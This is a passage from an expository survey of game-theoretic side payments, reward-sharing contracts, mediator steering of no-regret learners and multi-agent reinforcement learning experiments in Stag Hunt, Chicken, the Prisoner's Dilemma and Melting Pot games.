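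Players can copy the part of the scheme that requires no actual payment. In Stag Hunt, each can promise to pay the other 1.01 if it forages while the other hunts. These promises make hunting dominant, so both players hunt and no money changes hands. A reward-sharing contract that makes hunting dominant, by contrast, requires each player to give up a third of its reward. The promises work on players who can recognise a dominant action, but learners may need actual payments for a while before they find it.

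### Promises that make things worse

So far, players have used promises to encourage cooperation. They can also use them to gain an advantage. Jackson and Wilkie (2005), in *Endogenous games and mechanisms*, examine what happens when self-interested players may promise whatever they like. There are two stages:

1. All players simultaneously make binding promises. Each can promise any non-negative payment to any other player for any combination of actions, including its own.
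2. The players see all the promises and play the game with the altered rewards.

Jackson and Wilkie find that the result is not always efficient, even though everybody knows everything about the game and contracts cost nothing to write.

The analysis depends on each player's "solo payoff", the most that player can secure by making promises when nobody else makes any. If those promises leave more than one equilibrium, the solo payoff is what the player gets in the one that is worst for it. With two players, an outcome can be supported if its total payoff can be divided so that each player gets at least its solo payoff. A player will not accept less, because it can promise to return whatever the other pays it in each outcome, and also make the promises it would have made alone. This argument is weaker with three or more players, because no player can cancel a payment between two others.

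In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player's best solo plan is to defect while paying the other player just over 1 to cooperate, which earns it almost 3. The two players' solo payoffs add up to 6, the same total they earn if both cooperate, so cooperation can be supported with an equal division. If the reward for defecting against a cooperator rises from 4 to 5, the same plan earns almost 4. The solo payoffs then add up to 8, but cooperation still earns only 6 in total, so whatever promises the players make, at least one of them wants to change its own.

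The next table repeats the calculation for the other games.

| Game | Solo payoff of each player | Total if both cooperate | Can cooperation be supported? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 3 | 6 | yes, just |
| Prisoner's Dilemma with more fear | 2.5 | 6 | yes |
| Prisoner's Dilemma with more greed | 4 | 6 | no |
| Chicken | 4 | 6 | no |
| Stag Hunt | 4 | 8 | yes, just |

In symmetric Prisoner's Dilemmas like these, cooperation can be supported only if greed is no larger than fear. This reverses Roesch and colleagues' condition for sharing at the selfishness level. Greed makes the solo plan more attractive, but fear raises the payment the player has to make to compensate a lone cooperator.

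In the game with more greed, s* is 3/5, so two players under a contract that let each keep just under 60% of its rewards would cooperate. Getting them to choose such a contract is harder when each can see a better deal for itself.

In Chicken, one player can promise to pay the other 2 if the first cooperates and the second defects. Yielding to a defector would then leave the first player with −1, which is worse than the 0 from a clash, so a promise that looks generous makes defecting dominant for the player who made it. The second player sees this and yields. The first gets 4, the second gets 1, and the payment is never made. If both players make this promise at once, both defect and get 0.

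Geffner, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025), in *Maximizing Social Welfare with Side Payments*, use an uneven version of Chicken to show that such a promise can destroy a good equilibrium. In the best outcome, which is already stable, the first player gets 1 and the second gets 2. The first player promises to pay the second 20 only in that outcome, which makes going straight the first player's dominant strategy. The first player then gets 2 and the second gets 0, so the total falls from 3 to 2.

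### Why a player might refuse to sign

A reward-sharing contract that takes effect only if everyone signs is safer than a set of separate promises, since any player can block it. But whether a player wants to sign depends on what it expects to happen without the contract. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player gets 3 with the contract and 1 without it, so both should sign. In Stag Hunt, each player gets 4 with the contract, which equals the best outcome without it and is much better than foraging.

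Willis and colleagues concede that in Chicken, a player who expects the other to yield has no reason to sign. It would get 4 without the contract and 3 with it. The player who expects to yield would gain 2 from the contract, so it could offer the other between 1 and 2 to sign. In the game's remaining equilibrium, neither knows who will yield and both choose at random with equal probability. Each then expects 2 without the contract, so both want it. Whether a player wants the contract therefore depends on who, if anyone, has the stronger position beforehand.

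Some players would share part of their reward without any agreement. If one player in the Prisoner's Dilemma gives away just over a third of its reward, the other prefers to cooperate. The giver then defects and keeps almost 2.67 instead of 1. If both give away exactly a quarter, neither gains by changing its share, provided both cooperate when they are indifferent between cooperating and defecting.

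Ellingsen and Paltseva (2016), in *Confining the Coase Theorem*, extend the analysis from one-sided promises to negotiated contracts. The Coase theorem is the idea that people who are free to bargain will reach an efficient result. In their model, this holds for two players, whether or not they have to take part in the negotiations. With more players and voluntary participation, there are situations in which every equilibrium that Ellingsen and Paltseva consider plausible is inefficient. Public goods are the main example, because some players stay out of the negotiations on purpose. They may hope that the others will sign a contract without them.

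A small public goods game shows why players are tempted not to contribute. Three players have one dollar each, and the organiser doubles all contributions and divides them equally among the three. If everyone contributes, each player ends up with $2.00. If only two contribute, they end up with $1.33 each and the third player ends up with $2.33.

The two contributors still do better than the $1.00 they would have without a contract. They can keep cooperation stable if each keeps just under two thirds of its own rewards and gives the rest to the other. They might threaten to contribute nothing unless the third player signs, but carrying out the threat would hurt them, so the third player has little reason to believe it. Each of the three would like to be the one who stays out.

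### Smaller steps

Geffner and colleagues argue that side payments cause trouble because a single promise can transform the game before anyone can react. One solution would be a second vote in which any player could cancel all the promises. They show that players could then achieve any division of the highest possible total that leaves everyone better off than in an equilibrium of the original game. They consider the power to cancel unrealistic when promises are separate and binding, though a contract that every player must sign has much the same effect.

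Their alternative is to let players make promises only in small steps:

1. Each player promises payments for any outcomes it likes, up to a small cap δ per outcome. It can promise the money to other players or promise to burn it.
2. The promises become public and binding.
3. Everyone votes on whether to continue. If all agree, they return to the first step. Otherwise, they play the game with the promises made so far.

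This helps, for example, in the Prisoner's Dilemma with more greed. Suppose the cap is 0.5, and in each round both players promise to burn another 0.5 if they defect against a cooperator. After five rounds, exploiting a cooperator would bring 5 − 2.5 = 2.5, less than the 3 from cooperating, so both players cooperate and burn nothing.

If a player departs from this plan, the other ends the negotiations and both defect, which leaves each with 1. The cap makes this threat credible. To get the other to cooperate while defecting itself, the deviating player would have to promise more than 1, but it can promise only 0.5 before the other ends the negotiations.

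Geffner and colleagues prove that this approach works for any finite game with a non-degenerate Nash equilibrium, roughly one that survives small changes to the rewards. For any division of the highest possible total that gives every player more than it gets in such an equilibrium, there is a small enough cap for which a subgame-perfect equilibrium of the whole process leads to that division.

The exclusion of degenerate equilibria matters. In one of the paper's examples, two players get 5 each in an equilibrium where each is indifferent between two actions. One player can break that tie with a tiny promised payment and steer the game to an outcome that gives it at least 9 and the other only 2, although the highest possible total is 12.

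The theorem also doesn't determine how the players divide the total payoff. In Chicken, if the players expect one of them to yield, the guarantee covers divisions that give that player more than 1 and the other more than 4. It covers an equal division of 3 each only if the fallback is the equilibrium in which both players choose at random. Each player prefers a different division. Geffner and colleagues suggest agreeing on a default, such as an equal split of the gain.

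They acknowledge that the theorem does not guarantee that players will find a good outcome, since the negotiations can also have bad equilibria. They expect the bad equilibria to stay close to the equilibria of the original game, because any player can end the process after the first small round. The number of rounds is another practical problem, since it grows in proportion to 1/δ and the theorem does not give a usable value for δ.

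### Narrower promises

Another safeguard is to let players pay only for the other player's action. The aggressive promise in Chicken works because it depends on the promiser's own action. Under this restriction, the payment is the same whatever the payer does. As Goranko and Turrini observe, such an offer never changes the payer's preferences between its own actions, so a player cannot use it to commit itself to defecting.

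This restriction also helps in the Prisoner's Dilemma with more greed. If each player offers 2 for the other's cooperation, both cooperating is an equilibrium of the altered game. If one player cuts its offer to save money, there is an equilibrium in which that player still cooperates to earn the other's 2 while the other defects. The player that cut its offer then gets 2 instead of 3. If players expect that response, neither cuts its offer. With unrestricted promises, the player could have handed back the other's payment and removed its own reason to cooperate.

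Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar (2026), in *Equilibrium with Internal Transfers*, build a general scheme from payments of this kind. The players start with a prescribed action for each of them, or a prescribed way of randomising. Each player then promises payments to others, and every payment depends only on whether the recipient sticks to its part. Two conditions have to hold:

- **Stability:** the payments a player receives are at least as large as what it could gain by deviating.
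- **Compatibility:** what a player pays to any group is no more than it would lose if that group did its worst.

Liu and colleagues illustrate this with a Prisoner's Dilemma in which mutual cooperation pays 0.6 each, mutual defection pays 0.2 each, and a lone defector gets 1 while the cooperator gets 0. If each player pays the other 0.4, the payments meet both conditions and cancel out. In the example game used here, any payment from 1 to 3 would work, since these are the values of k and B when both players cooperate. A player can work out the upper limit from how much the other could hurt it, without knowing what the other stands to gain.

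Their strongest result without a mediator is that payments of this kind can support any outcome with the highest total reward in a polymatrix game, where each player's reward is the sum of its rewards from separate two-player games. The networks that Willis and colleagues studied have this structure. In the tycoon network with twenty players, the tycoon can pay 1 to each of the other nineteen for cooperating, and each of them can pay 1 to the tycoon. The payments cancel, and the tycoon keeps its full 57. Making cooperation dominant by sharing rewards would instead require at least one player to give up about 86% of its own reward.

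Finding the best outcome can still be computationally hard. The fast algorithm that Liu and colleagues propose finds an outcome where no player can raise the group's total by more than a small amount by changing only its own behaviour, but that total may be below the highest possible. In Stag Hunt, for example, joint foraging qualifies if the total falls when only one player starts to hunt. It does not qualify with the payoffs used here, because a single hunter raises the total from 2 to 3.

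The scheme's two conditions rule out gains from withdrawing a payment or from taking a different action, but a player might also gain by doing both. Liu and colleagues prove that in some two-player games, no payment plan of this kind makes the best outcome a Nash equilibrium of the full two-stage process. Their basic result treats each player's choice of payments and later choice of action as if they were made by separate people with the same interests.

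A mediator can close the gap by combining the payments and prescribed actions into one binding offer, which each player must accept in full or decline. This can support the best outcome in any finite game, but it requires a trusted third party and comes close to a contract that fixes what everyone will do.

### What people offered each other

*Endogenous Transfers in the Prisoner's Dilemma Game* (Charness, Fréchette and Qin, 2005) tested whether people would choose suitable payments. The experiment had nine sessions of 16 participants each at the University of California, Santa Barbara. It used three versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma, each played in two sessions with payments and one without. Participants played 25 rounds, with partners and roles redrawn at random each round.

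In the sessions with payments, each player first made a binding offer to pay the other a chosen amount for cooperating. After seeing both offers, the players chose simultaneously whether to cooperate. The next table gives the rewards in cents, with player 1's first.

| Game | Both cooperate | Only player 1 cooperates | Only player 2 cooperates | Both defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40, 52 | 8, 60 | 52, 8 | 28, 24 |
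| 2 | 32, 52 | 4, 60 | 40, 8 | 20, 24 |
| 3 | 44, 36 | 8, 44 | 52, 0 | 32, 28 |

In Game 1, player 1 gains 12 by defecting against a cooperator, so player 2 has to offer at least 12. If player 2 offers more than 20, player 1 will cooperate whatever player 2 does, and player 2 could have paid less. By the same reasoning, player 1 should offer between 8 and 16. Any pair of offers in these ranges is consistent with cooperation in a subgame-perfect equilibrium.

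Such offers do not make cooperation dominant. With offers of 12 from player 1 and 16 from player 2, cooperating against a cooperator pays player 1 44 instead of 40, but cooperating against a defector pays 24 instead of 28, so the game becomes something like a Stag Hunt. In theory, the players should still cooperate in Games 1 and 2. If player 2 expected both to defect, it could offer 21, which would secure player 1's cooperation and leave player 2 with at least 39 instead of 24. Few people are likely to reason this far in an experiment, and in Game 3 the argument fails for many pairs of offers.

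Payments nevertheless made a large difference:

| Game | Player 1 should offer | Player 2 should offer | Cooperation without payments | Cooperation with payments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 to 16 | 12 to 20 | 15.8% | 53.9% |
| 2 | 8 to 16 | 8 to 16 | 17.5% | 68.1% |
| 3 | 8 to 28 | 8 to 24 | 10.8% | 42.9% |

In Game 3, the two offers must also not be too far apart. The lower cooperation rate in this game fits the weaker theoretical prediction, but cooperation also raised the joint reward by only 20 cents, compared with 40 in the other two games.

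About 68% of the offer pairs made joint cooperation an equilibrium of the altered game, but many pairs of players still failed to cooperate. The participants may have been better than most people at choosing such payments, since Charness and colleagues recruited students with high grades or a background in mathematics or science. An earlier experiment by Andreoni and Varian, in which suitable payments made cooperation dominant, found a smaller increase in cooperation, from 26% to about 50%.

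The smallest sufficient offer only matched what the recipient could gain by defecting, so it gave them no positive reason to cooperate. With other features of the offers held constant, mutual cooperation was about 32 percentage points less likely when at least one offer was at this minimum. People were also more likely to cooperate the more they were offered, even within the range where theory predicts no difference. A designer who wants people to cooperate should therefore offer more than the minimum, and the same caution seems sensible for a reward-sharing contract at exactly s*.

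Equal offers worked especially well. The next table shows the rate of mutual cooperation for offers in the predicted range, excluding those at the minimum.

| Effect of the offers on final rewards | Game 1 | Game 2 | Game 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, because the offers are equal | 94% | 73% | 40% |
| The players' rewards move closer together | 65% | 71% | 40% |
| The players' rewards move further apart | 60% | 55% | 25% |

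The 94% comes from only 17 pairs, but a regression across all three games gives a similar result. Equal offers raised the chance of mutual cooperation by about 21 percentage points compared with offers that widened the gap, and offers that narrowed the gap raised it by about 13. If people mainly disliked inequality, narrowing the gap should have worked best. Charness and colleagues suggest that equal offers may signal that both players understand the problem, or make it easier to expect cooperation. Since the players chose their own offers, those who made equal offers may also have been more cooperative to begin with.

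In Game 2, the smallest offers that gave both players a positive reason to cooperate happened to be equal, at 9 cents each. Players made this pair of offers 27 times, and both cooperated in 23 of those cases. The corresponding pair in Game 1 was 9 and 13 cents, and nobody chose it.

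## How the size of the transfer changes learning

A contract can make cooperation stable without getting agents to cooperate. Learning agents usually start with some other behaviour, perhaps one they learned before the contract existed, and they move towards cooperation only if their own experience leads them to. The share of reward they exchange affects both which behaviour they settle on and how long they take to settle on it.

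### How cooperation spreads

Replicator dynamics, a model from evolutionary biology, makes both effects easy to calculate. Imagine a large population whose members meet in random pairs to play a game. Each member either always cooperates or always defects, and members gradually switch to whichever behaviour earns more. Let p be the fraction of the population that cooperates, and let A be the average reward of a cooperator minus that of a defector. Then

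rate of change of p = p × (1 − p) × A

Cooperation spreads when A is positive and declines when A is negative. Change is slow when p is close to 0 or 1, because almost all learners already behave the same way.

The equation also approximates individual learners that use a common method called multiplicative weights. After each round, such a learner raises the odds of the action that would have earned more, by a larger factor when the difference in earnings is larger. If two of these learners start alike and adjust in small steps, p is each one's probability of cooperating. The unit of time depends on how quickly the players adjust and on the scale of their rewards, so only comparisons between times are meaningful.

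### The smallest transfer is the slowest

In the example Prisoner's Dilemma, a player who keeps a share s earns 3 − 4s more by cooperating than by defecting, whatever the other player does. So A is 3 − 4s at every p, and the odds of cooperation, p/(1 − p), grow exponentially at that rate. Going from 1% to 99% cooperation means raising the odds from 1/99 to 99, which takes about 9.2/(3 − 4s) units of time.

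| Retained share | Advantage of cooperating | Time from 1% to 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 9 |
| 0.6 | 0.60 | 15 |
| 0.7 | 0.20 | 46 |
| 0.74 | 0.04 | 230 |
| 0.75 | 0 | never |

Players who share barely enough eventually cooperate, but they take 25 times as long as players who share equally. The first bit of extra sharing helps the most. Lowering s from 0.74 to 0.7 makes learning five times as fast, while another fivefold speedup requires lowering s to 0.5.

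Learning before the contract adds to the delay. Suppose the players learn without a contract for 20 units of time, during which the odds of cooperation shrink at a rate of 1. If they then sign a contract with s = 0.5, they need another 20 units to return to their starting odds. With s = 0.7 they need 100, and with s = 0.74 they need 500. A group that wants to keep the transfer small should therefore sign early.

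Reinforcement learners find this even harder, because they must estimate the advantage from rewards that also depend on their partner's actions. If the partner cooperates half the time and s = 0.74, the partner's choice moves an agent's reward between about 1 and 3, while the agent's own choice changes it by only 0.04. The agent has to try each action about 4,800 times before the difference reaches two standard errors. With the same partner at s = 0.5, a handful of tries is enough.

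### Where the players start, and where they stop

In Stag Hunt, the advantage of hunting depends on how many others hunt:

A = 2p + 2 − 3s

This is positive when p is above (3s − 2)/2. A population that starts above that point ends up hunting, and one that starts below it ends up foraging. Sharing enlarges hunting's basin of attraction, which is the set of starting points that lead to hunting. Each additional 10% of reward that the players exchange lowers the share of hunters needed at the start by 15 percentage points.

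In Chicken, the sign in front of p is reversed:

A = 4 − 3s − 2p

When s, the share of their own reward that players keep, is above 2/3, cooperating earns more than defecting if cooperators are rare and less if they are common. From any mixed start, the population therefore settles where the fraction of cooperators is p = (4 − 3s)/2. This fraction rises gradually as players transfer more of their reward.

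| Retained share | Stag Hunt: hunters needed at the start | Chicken: cooperators at the end | Chicken: average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | more than 50% | 50% | 2.00 |
| 0.9 | more than 35% | 65% | 2.41 |
| 0.8 | more than 20% | 80% | 2.72 |
| 0.7 | more than 5% | 95% | 2.95 |
| 2/3 | any | 100% | 3.00 |

Chicken and Stag Hunt have the same threshold, s* = 2/3, but sharing less than it requires still helps in both games. Chicken players who pass on a fifth of their rewards obtain 72% of the possible gain. Stag Hunt players who do the same end up cooperating unless very few of them hunt stag at the start. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, players who pass on a fifth still end up defecting, though more slowly than they would without a contract.

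Sharing also helps a Stag Hunt population converge on hunting stag faster when it would have done so anyway. Starting from 60% hunters, the population takes about 6.4 units of time to reach 99% without a contract and 3.2 with s = 0.8.

At the threshold, learning in these two games is slow but does not stop, because cooperating loses its advantage against only one kind of opponent. In both games, cooperators take about 54 units of time to grow from 1% to 99% of the population. In Stag Hunt, 46 of those units pass before hunters reach 10%, because early hunters mostly meet foragers. In Chicken, the rise from 90% to 99% takes 46 units, because the remaining defectors mostly meet cooperators and do almost as well.

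Starting points can also matter in the Prisoner's Dilemma if players meet repeatedly and choose whole sequences of moves. *Convergence of Replicator Dynamics in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with Restarts* (2026) identifies a set of starting populations from which cooperation emerges in such a game. A contract too weak to make cooperation dominant might still help by enlarging such a set, but nobody seems to have calculated by how much.

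### Prosocial learners in Stag Hunts

An early test with learning agents comes from Peysakhovich and Lerer. Two of their prosocial agents have the same incentives as two players under a contract. The theory behind the test matches the calculation above. Suppose joint hunting pays h, joint foraging pays m, foraging while the other hunts pays c, and hunting alone pays g. An agent that gives its own reward a weight of s and its partner's a weight of 1 − s prefers to hunt if it thinks its partner will hunt with a probability of at least

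((m − g) − (1 − s)(c − g)) / (h + m − g − c)

With the payoffs used here, this is (3s − 2)/2 again.

In their matrix game, each agent received a reward of 2 if both hunted, and 1 if it foraged, whatever the other agent did. They varied the reward for hunting alone and trained pairs of agents by policy gradient, a method that makes actions more likely when they have led to higher rewards. Each agent was either selfish, learning only from its own reward, or prosocial, weighting both agents' rewards equally. Selfish pairs did poorly when the reward for hunting alone was low. Making one agent prosocial helped almost as much as making both prosocial, though neither guaranteed success.

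The formula explains why there was no guarantee. If a lone hunter loses 4, a selfish agent needs to be 83% sure that its partner will hunt, and an agent with equal weights needs to be 42% sure. Equal weights cannot reduce the required confidence to zero, because a lone hunter lowers the total reward. The game therefore fails the first condition for a social dilemma, and no amount of sharing makes hunting dominant.

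With five agents, making one prosocial greatly raised the chance that everyone would hunt if the other four played only with that agent, but made little difference if all five played with each other. Peysakhovich and Lerer also tried a game in which each agent's effort reduces its own reward, but everyone benefits in proportion to the lowest effort in the group. Coordination remained poor even when all five agents were prosocial and the benefit was large. An agent that raises its effort above the minimum helps nobody until the others follow, so a stake in their rewards gives it no reason to go first.

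The next experiments used Markov games on a 5 × 5 grid, where the agents learned from images of the board over 200,000 episodes or more. In one game, an agent could pick a young plant for 1 point or wait until it matured, when picking it gave both agents 2 points. A single prosocial agent helped, because random behaviour often led to mature plants and a partner could easily learn to wait. In another game, a stag chased the nearer agent. An agent that touched the stag alone lost points, while two agents that reached it together gained 5 each. A single prosocial agent helped little in this game, because an agent exploring at random usually met the stag alone and learned to avoid it.

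Agents learn only from what they happen to try, so a contract can give them the right incentives and still leave them in a bad equilibrium. The experiments compare only no sharing and equal sharing, so they give limited evidence about how much sharing is enough.

### What equal division hides

So far, more sharing has always made cooperation easier to learn. But Peysakhovich and Lerer warn that caring about others' rewards can also slow learning, because those rewards vary for reasons unrelated to the agent's own behaviour. Working out which agent's behaviour produced a reward is called the credit assignment problem.

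The trade-off is that sharing rewards makes it harder for a villager to notice improvements to their own harvest. Suppose one of the seven villagers finds a quicker way to carry wood, which raises their own harvest and affects nobody else. Assume also that all seven harvests fluctuate independently and by the same amount. After the exchange, the improvement counts only s times as much in the villager's reward, which now also includes the neighbours' fluctuations. The villager therefore needs 1 + (n − 1)w² times as many tries to notice the improvement as with no sharing, where w is the weight on each neighbour's reward relative to the villager's own.

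| Retained share | Net loss from overlogging | Tries needed to notice a private improvement |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 0 | 1.7 times as many |
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 1.9 times |
| 0.25 | 1.25 | 2.5 times |
| 0.2 | 2 | 3.7 times |
| 1/7 | 2.9 | 7 times |

The villagers struggle to learn that overlogging is bad for them when the transfer is near the threshold of 1/3, and to learn how to log well when it is near equal division. The best size is probably somewhere in between, and it depends on how much skill the task requires and how noisy the rewards are.

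Experiments with drones are consistent with this. *Scaling up Energy-Aware Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Mission-Oriented Drone Networks* (2026) compares drones that receive individual rewards with drones that all receive the same reward. As the area and the number of drones grew, the success rate with the shared reward dropped sharply. The gap between individual and shared rewards was smaller when there were more tasks to find, because the drones then got useful feedback more often.

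Poor credit assignment can also leave some agents idle. If one agent does most of the work and the team succeeds, its idle partner receives the same reward and learns to stay idle. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) lists this among five recurring failures in teams of language models.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning*, trained pairs of agents to solve mathematical problems together. One agent planned and monitored the work while the other carried out the steps, and both received the same reward for the final answer. As training went on, the second agent contributed less and less, often just summarising or copying what the first had written. The pair scored 75.0 on a standard set of problems before training and 74.4 afterwards. When the researchers gave each step credit for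 its influence on later steps and made other changes to the method, the score rose to 78.4.

The shared reward was only part of the cause. The training method also divided each update by the number of turns in the conversation, which favoured short conversations in which one agent did little. Removing this division reduced the problem but did not eliminate it.

Other results suggest that a team reward does not always hinder learning. *Avalon-M1* (2026) reports that in the combat game StarCraft, independent learners with a team reward have matched methods designed to estimate each agent's contribution. Those learners shared one set of parameters, so when any of them learned something useful, all of them improved. This may have kept them from becoming idle.

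Sharing too little can be just as damaging. *Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design* (2026) describes a cooking game in which only one of two chefs can reach the ingredients. The agents learned to cooperate when both received credit for intermediate steps. When only the chef who performed a step received credit, the chef with the ingredients mostly stopped passing them on. Useful placements of ingredients fell from 13.8 to 2.1 per episode, and the team's return fell to 0.4.

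The best learning algorithm may also depend on how much reward agents share. *Coopetition-Gym v1* (2026) compares independent learners with methods that use information about all the agents during training. The methods with shared information perform better when rewards are private, independent learners perform better in some environments when agents partly share rewards, and the ranking changes again when rewards are fully cooperative. Learning speeds measured with one algorithm at one level of sharing therefore don't reliably predict learning speeds in other cases.

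### Learners without regret

Some predictions hold for a wide range of learning algorithms. *Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium* (Zhang, Farina and colleagues, 2024) assumes only that players have no regret. In a simple game, a player's regret is how much more it would have earned in total by playing the best single action in every round, given what the others did. A learner has no regret if its average regret per round tends to zero. Many standard algorithms, including multiplicative weights, guarantee this, and their total regret over T rounds typically grows no faster than the square root of T.

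This is enough to limit how often players defect under a contract. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each defection earns a player 3 − 4s less than cooperating would, so the number of defections cannot exceed the player's regret divided by 3 − 4s. Suppose a player's regret after 10,000 rounds is at most 100. It has then defected at most 100 times if s = 0.5, 500 times if s = 0.7, and 2,500 times if s = 0.74. These upper limits grow near the threshold in the same way as the times under replicator dynamics.

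Learners can have no regret and still do poorly. Two Stag Hunt players who forage for 100 rounds earn 100 each. They could have earned 400 by hunting together, but neither has any regret, because hunting alone would have earned nothing. If they share too little reward to make hunting dominant, they may need something else to move them out of this equilibrium.

### Paying learners to change course

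Zhang and colleagues study a mediator who watches the players and steers them to a better equilibrium by paying them. Unlike reward exchange, these payments add to the players' total reward because they come from outside the group. The mediator cannot take reward away, and it knows the game and an upper bound on the players' regret.

The mediator pays each player a small bonus for playing its part in the target equilibrium, and also compensates it if another player deviates. In Stag Hunt, the mediator could pay a bonus of β to anyone who hunts and an additional 1 to anyone who hunts alone. Hunting is then better than foraging by at least β, whatever the other player does. Unlike the outsider in *K-Implementation*, the mediator has to pay some of this compensation while the players are still learning.

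A large bonus works quickly but is expensive, since the mediator keeps paying it after the players have learned to hunt. The best bonus therefore shrinks as the number of rounds grows:

| Rounds | Regret, at most | Bonus β | Rounds a player forages, at most | Average payment per player, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100 | 0.1 | 10% | 0.2 |
| 100 million | 10,000 | 0.01 | 1% | 0.02 |

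The third column is the square root of the average regret per round. Dividing this average regret by β gives the limit on foraging. The average payment is at most the bonus plus the compensation for rounds in which the other player forages. Both limits are proportional to T^(−1/4), so the mediator needs 10,000 times as many rounds to make them ten times smaller.

The average payment tends to zero, but the total grows without bound. In the table, the limit on what each player receives in total rises from 2,000 to 2 million. Zhang and colleagues prove that no fixed total budget can work in general. In their example, a game has a good and a bad equilibrium, and the players stay in the bad one whenever the mediator's offers leave it stable. To make it unstable, the mediator must offer more than a certain amount, and the players can then choose an outcome that pays them that money before returning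 to the bad equilibrium. A fixed budget covers only a limited number of such rounds, so the players' total regret from them is small enough for a no-regret learner.

Steering also requires the target to be an equilibrium already. In an unaltered Prisoner's Dilemma, a mediator would have to pay each player at least 1 in every round, forever, to get both to cooperate. Reward exchange could help by first making cooperation an equilibrium. For example, in the version with more fear, players who keep 70% of their rewards face a game like Stag Hunt, in which they can still get stuck defecting. A mediator could then steer them to cooperation with payments whose average per round shrinks to zero. The players would keep more of their rewards than 62.5%, the most they could keep if cooperation had to be dominant.

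### What the outsider can see

In a game with several steps, the mediator may see only what happened, not what players would have done in situations that never arose. If it sees their full strategies, payments with a fixed cap per round are enough, and the average payment again falls as T to the power −1/4. If it sees only what happened, no single cap works for every game.

Zhang and colleagues show this with a version of Stag Hunt for n players. Usually, one randomly picked player chooses alone and earns something only by foraging. Occasionally, all the players choose in turn and earn a reward only if everybody hunts. A player cannot tell which case it is in. The mediator could reward hunting by a player who chooses alone, but then it would have to keep paying after everyone had learned to hunt. Alternatively, it can reward a player who hunts first when the next player does not hunt. That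 event becomes rarer as n grows, so the payment has to get larger.

Steering is still possible if the cap can rise with the number of rounds, T, but the average payment then falls only as T to the power −1/8. Halving it takes 256 times as many rounds, compared with 16 times when the mediator sees everything. Steering worked better in experiments than in theory. In most of the games that Zhang and colleagues tested, a cap of at most 8 times the largest reward was enough to bring the learners exactly to the target.

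A mediator can also start without knowing what the players want. In *Learning and Steering in Incomplete-Information Games* (Yorulmaz and Başar, 2026), it learns their preferences by varying its payments and watching how they respond. It also recommends actions and sees only what happened. The average payment still falls roughly as T to the power −1/8. The proof assumes that players learn separately in each setting the mediator creates, so what they learn while it tests them does not carry over when it starts to steer.

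This method was tested on a Stag Hunt in which a selfish player hunts only if it is at least two thirds sure that the other player will too. Across 20 runs, the players began following recommendations almost at once. The outcome improved more slowly because the mediator started by recommending hunting and foraging about equally often and took time to learn to always recommend hunting. From ten different starting points, both players first moved to hunting about half the time and then towards always hunting.

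The payments do not have to fall to zero if the result is worth the money. In *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) consider an outsider that maximises its own benefit minus what it pays. If that benefit equals the players' total reward in the Prisoner's Dilemma, the outsider does best by paying 2 in every round to raise the total from 2 to 6.

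## Measuring the threshold with trained agents

Calculating s* requires knowing what a cooperator gives up and what the others gain. In a matrix game, both numbers are in the payoff table. A Markov game has no such table, and it has too many possible policies for anyone to write one out. An agent that chose between just two actions at each of 2,000 steps would have about 10⁶⁰² possible action sequences, and a policy is more complex than a sequence because it also depends on what the agent sees. There is also no action called "cooperate". An agent might harvest with restraint for most of an episode and then strip the trees at the end, and it isn't obvious whether that counts as cooperation.

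Willis and colleagues therefore estimate s* by experiment. They count a group as fully cooperative if it earns as much in total as agents trained on a team reward, and they look for the largest share of their own reward that agents can keep while reaching that level. They start with agents that have already learned to be selfish, because if even these agents become cooperative under a contract, other agents probably would too.

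### The procedure

The experiment has three parts:

1. One agent learns the game alone. The researchers then add agents one at a time, training the group again after each addition, until it is complete. All agents keep their full rewards.
2. The same agents continue training under reward exchange. The researchers lower s in steps, and the agents train again after each step.
3. The researchers compare the total rewards at the end of each step. Their estimate of s* is the largest s for which the total is not significantly below the best one.

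Starting with one agent lets it learn how the world works before it has to deal with others. The second part has nine steps, over which the ratio of an agent's weight on its own reward to its weight on one co-player's reward falls from 20:1 to 1:1, which is a team reward.

All agents learn by proximal policy optimisation (PPO). Each has its own neural network, so different agents can take on different roles. Every stage lasts 9,000 episodes of 2,000 steps, or 18 million steps. For a game with seven agents, the whole procedure takes 16 stages, or 288 million steps. The researchers ran it with five random seeds, each giving the networks a different starting point.

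A one-sided Dunnett's test compares every other value of s with a single reference, the value with the highest average total. A value counts as worse than the reference if its p-value is below 0.1.

### Apples, a river and mushrooms

The three games come from Melting Pot, a collection of simulated worlds for testing how agents behave in groups.

In Commons Harvest, seven agents pick apples from four large and two small patches. Each apple is worth 1 to the agent that picks it. Apples regrow faster when more of them remain in the patch, but a patch that loses its last apple never recovers.

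In Clean Up, seven agents again earn 1 per apple, but pollution builds up in a nearby river and slows the growth of apples, which stops once pollution reaches 40%. Agents can clean the river, but they earn nothing for it. A single agent cannot clean the river fast enough to keep up with the standard pollution rate, so Willis and colleagues slowed both pollution and apple growth in proportion when fewer than seven agents were playing. They also started the agents from a policy that could already clean and harvest.

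Externality Mushrooms has five agents and four kinds of mushroom. A red mushroom gives a reward of 1 to the agent that eats it. A green one gives 2, divided among all five agents. A blue one gives 3, divided among the four agents that did not eat it. Eating an orange one destroys red mushrooms, so agents can use it to punish others. Eating a mushroom makes more of the same colour grow.

### What the agents did

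In Commons Harvest, groups of up to four agents kept the orchard in good condition without a contract. With five or more, the total reward collapsed. The agent that picks an apple gets all of it, but the whole group shares the loss from slower regrowth, so an agent in a larger group bears less of the damage it does. The seven selfish agents quickly ate all the apples, and nothing grew back.

The orchard then recovered when the agents shared rewards. The next table gives the total reward for shares near the threshold, averaged across the five seeds, with the standard deviation in brackets.

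| Own reward against one co-player's | Retained share | Commons Harvest | p-value | Clean Up | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5:1 | 0.45 | 208 (231) | 0.01 | | |
| 3:1 | 0.33 | 295 (171) | 0.01 | 3,646 (416) | below 0.01 |
| 5:2 | 0.29 | 540 (45) | best | 4,173 (374) | 0.06 |
| 2:1 | 0.25 | 510 (48) | 0.17 | 4,613 (439) | best |
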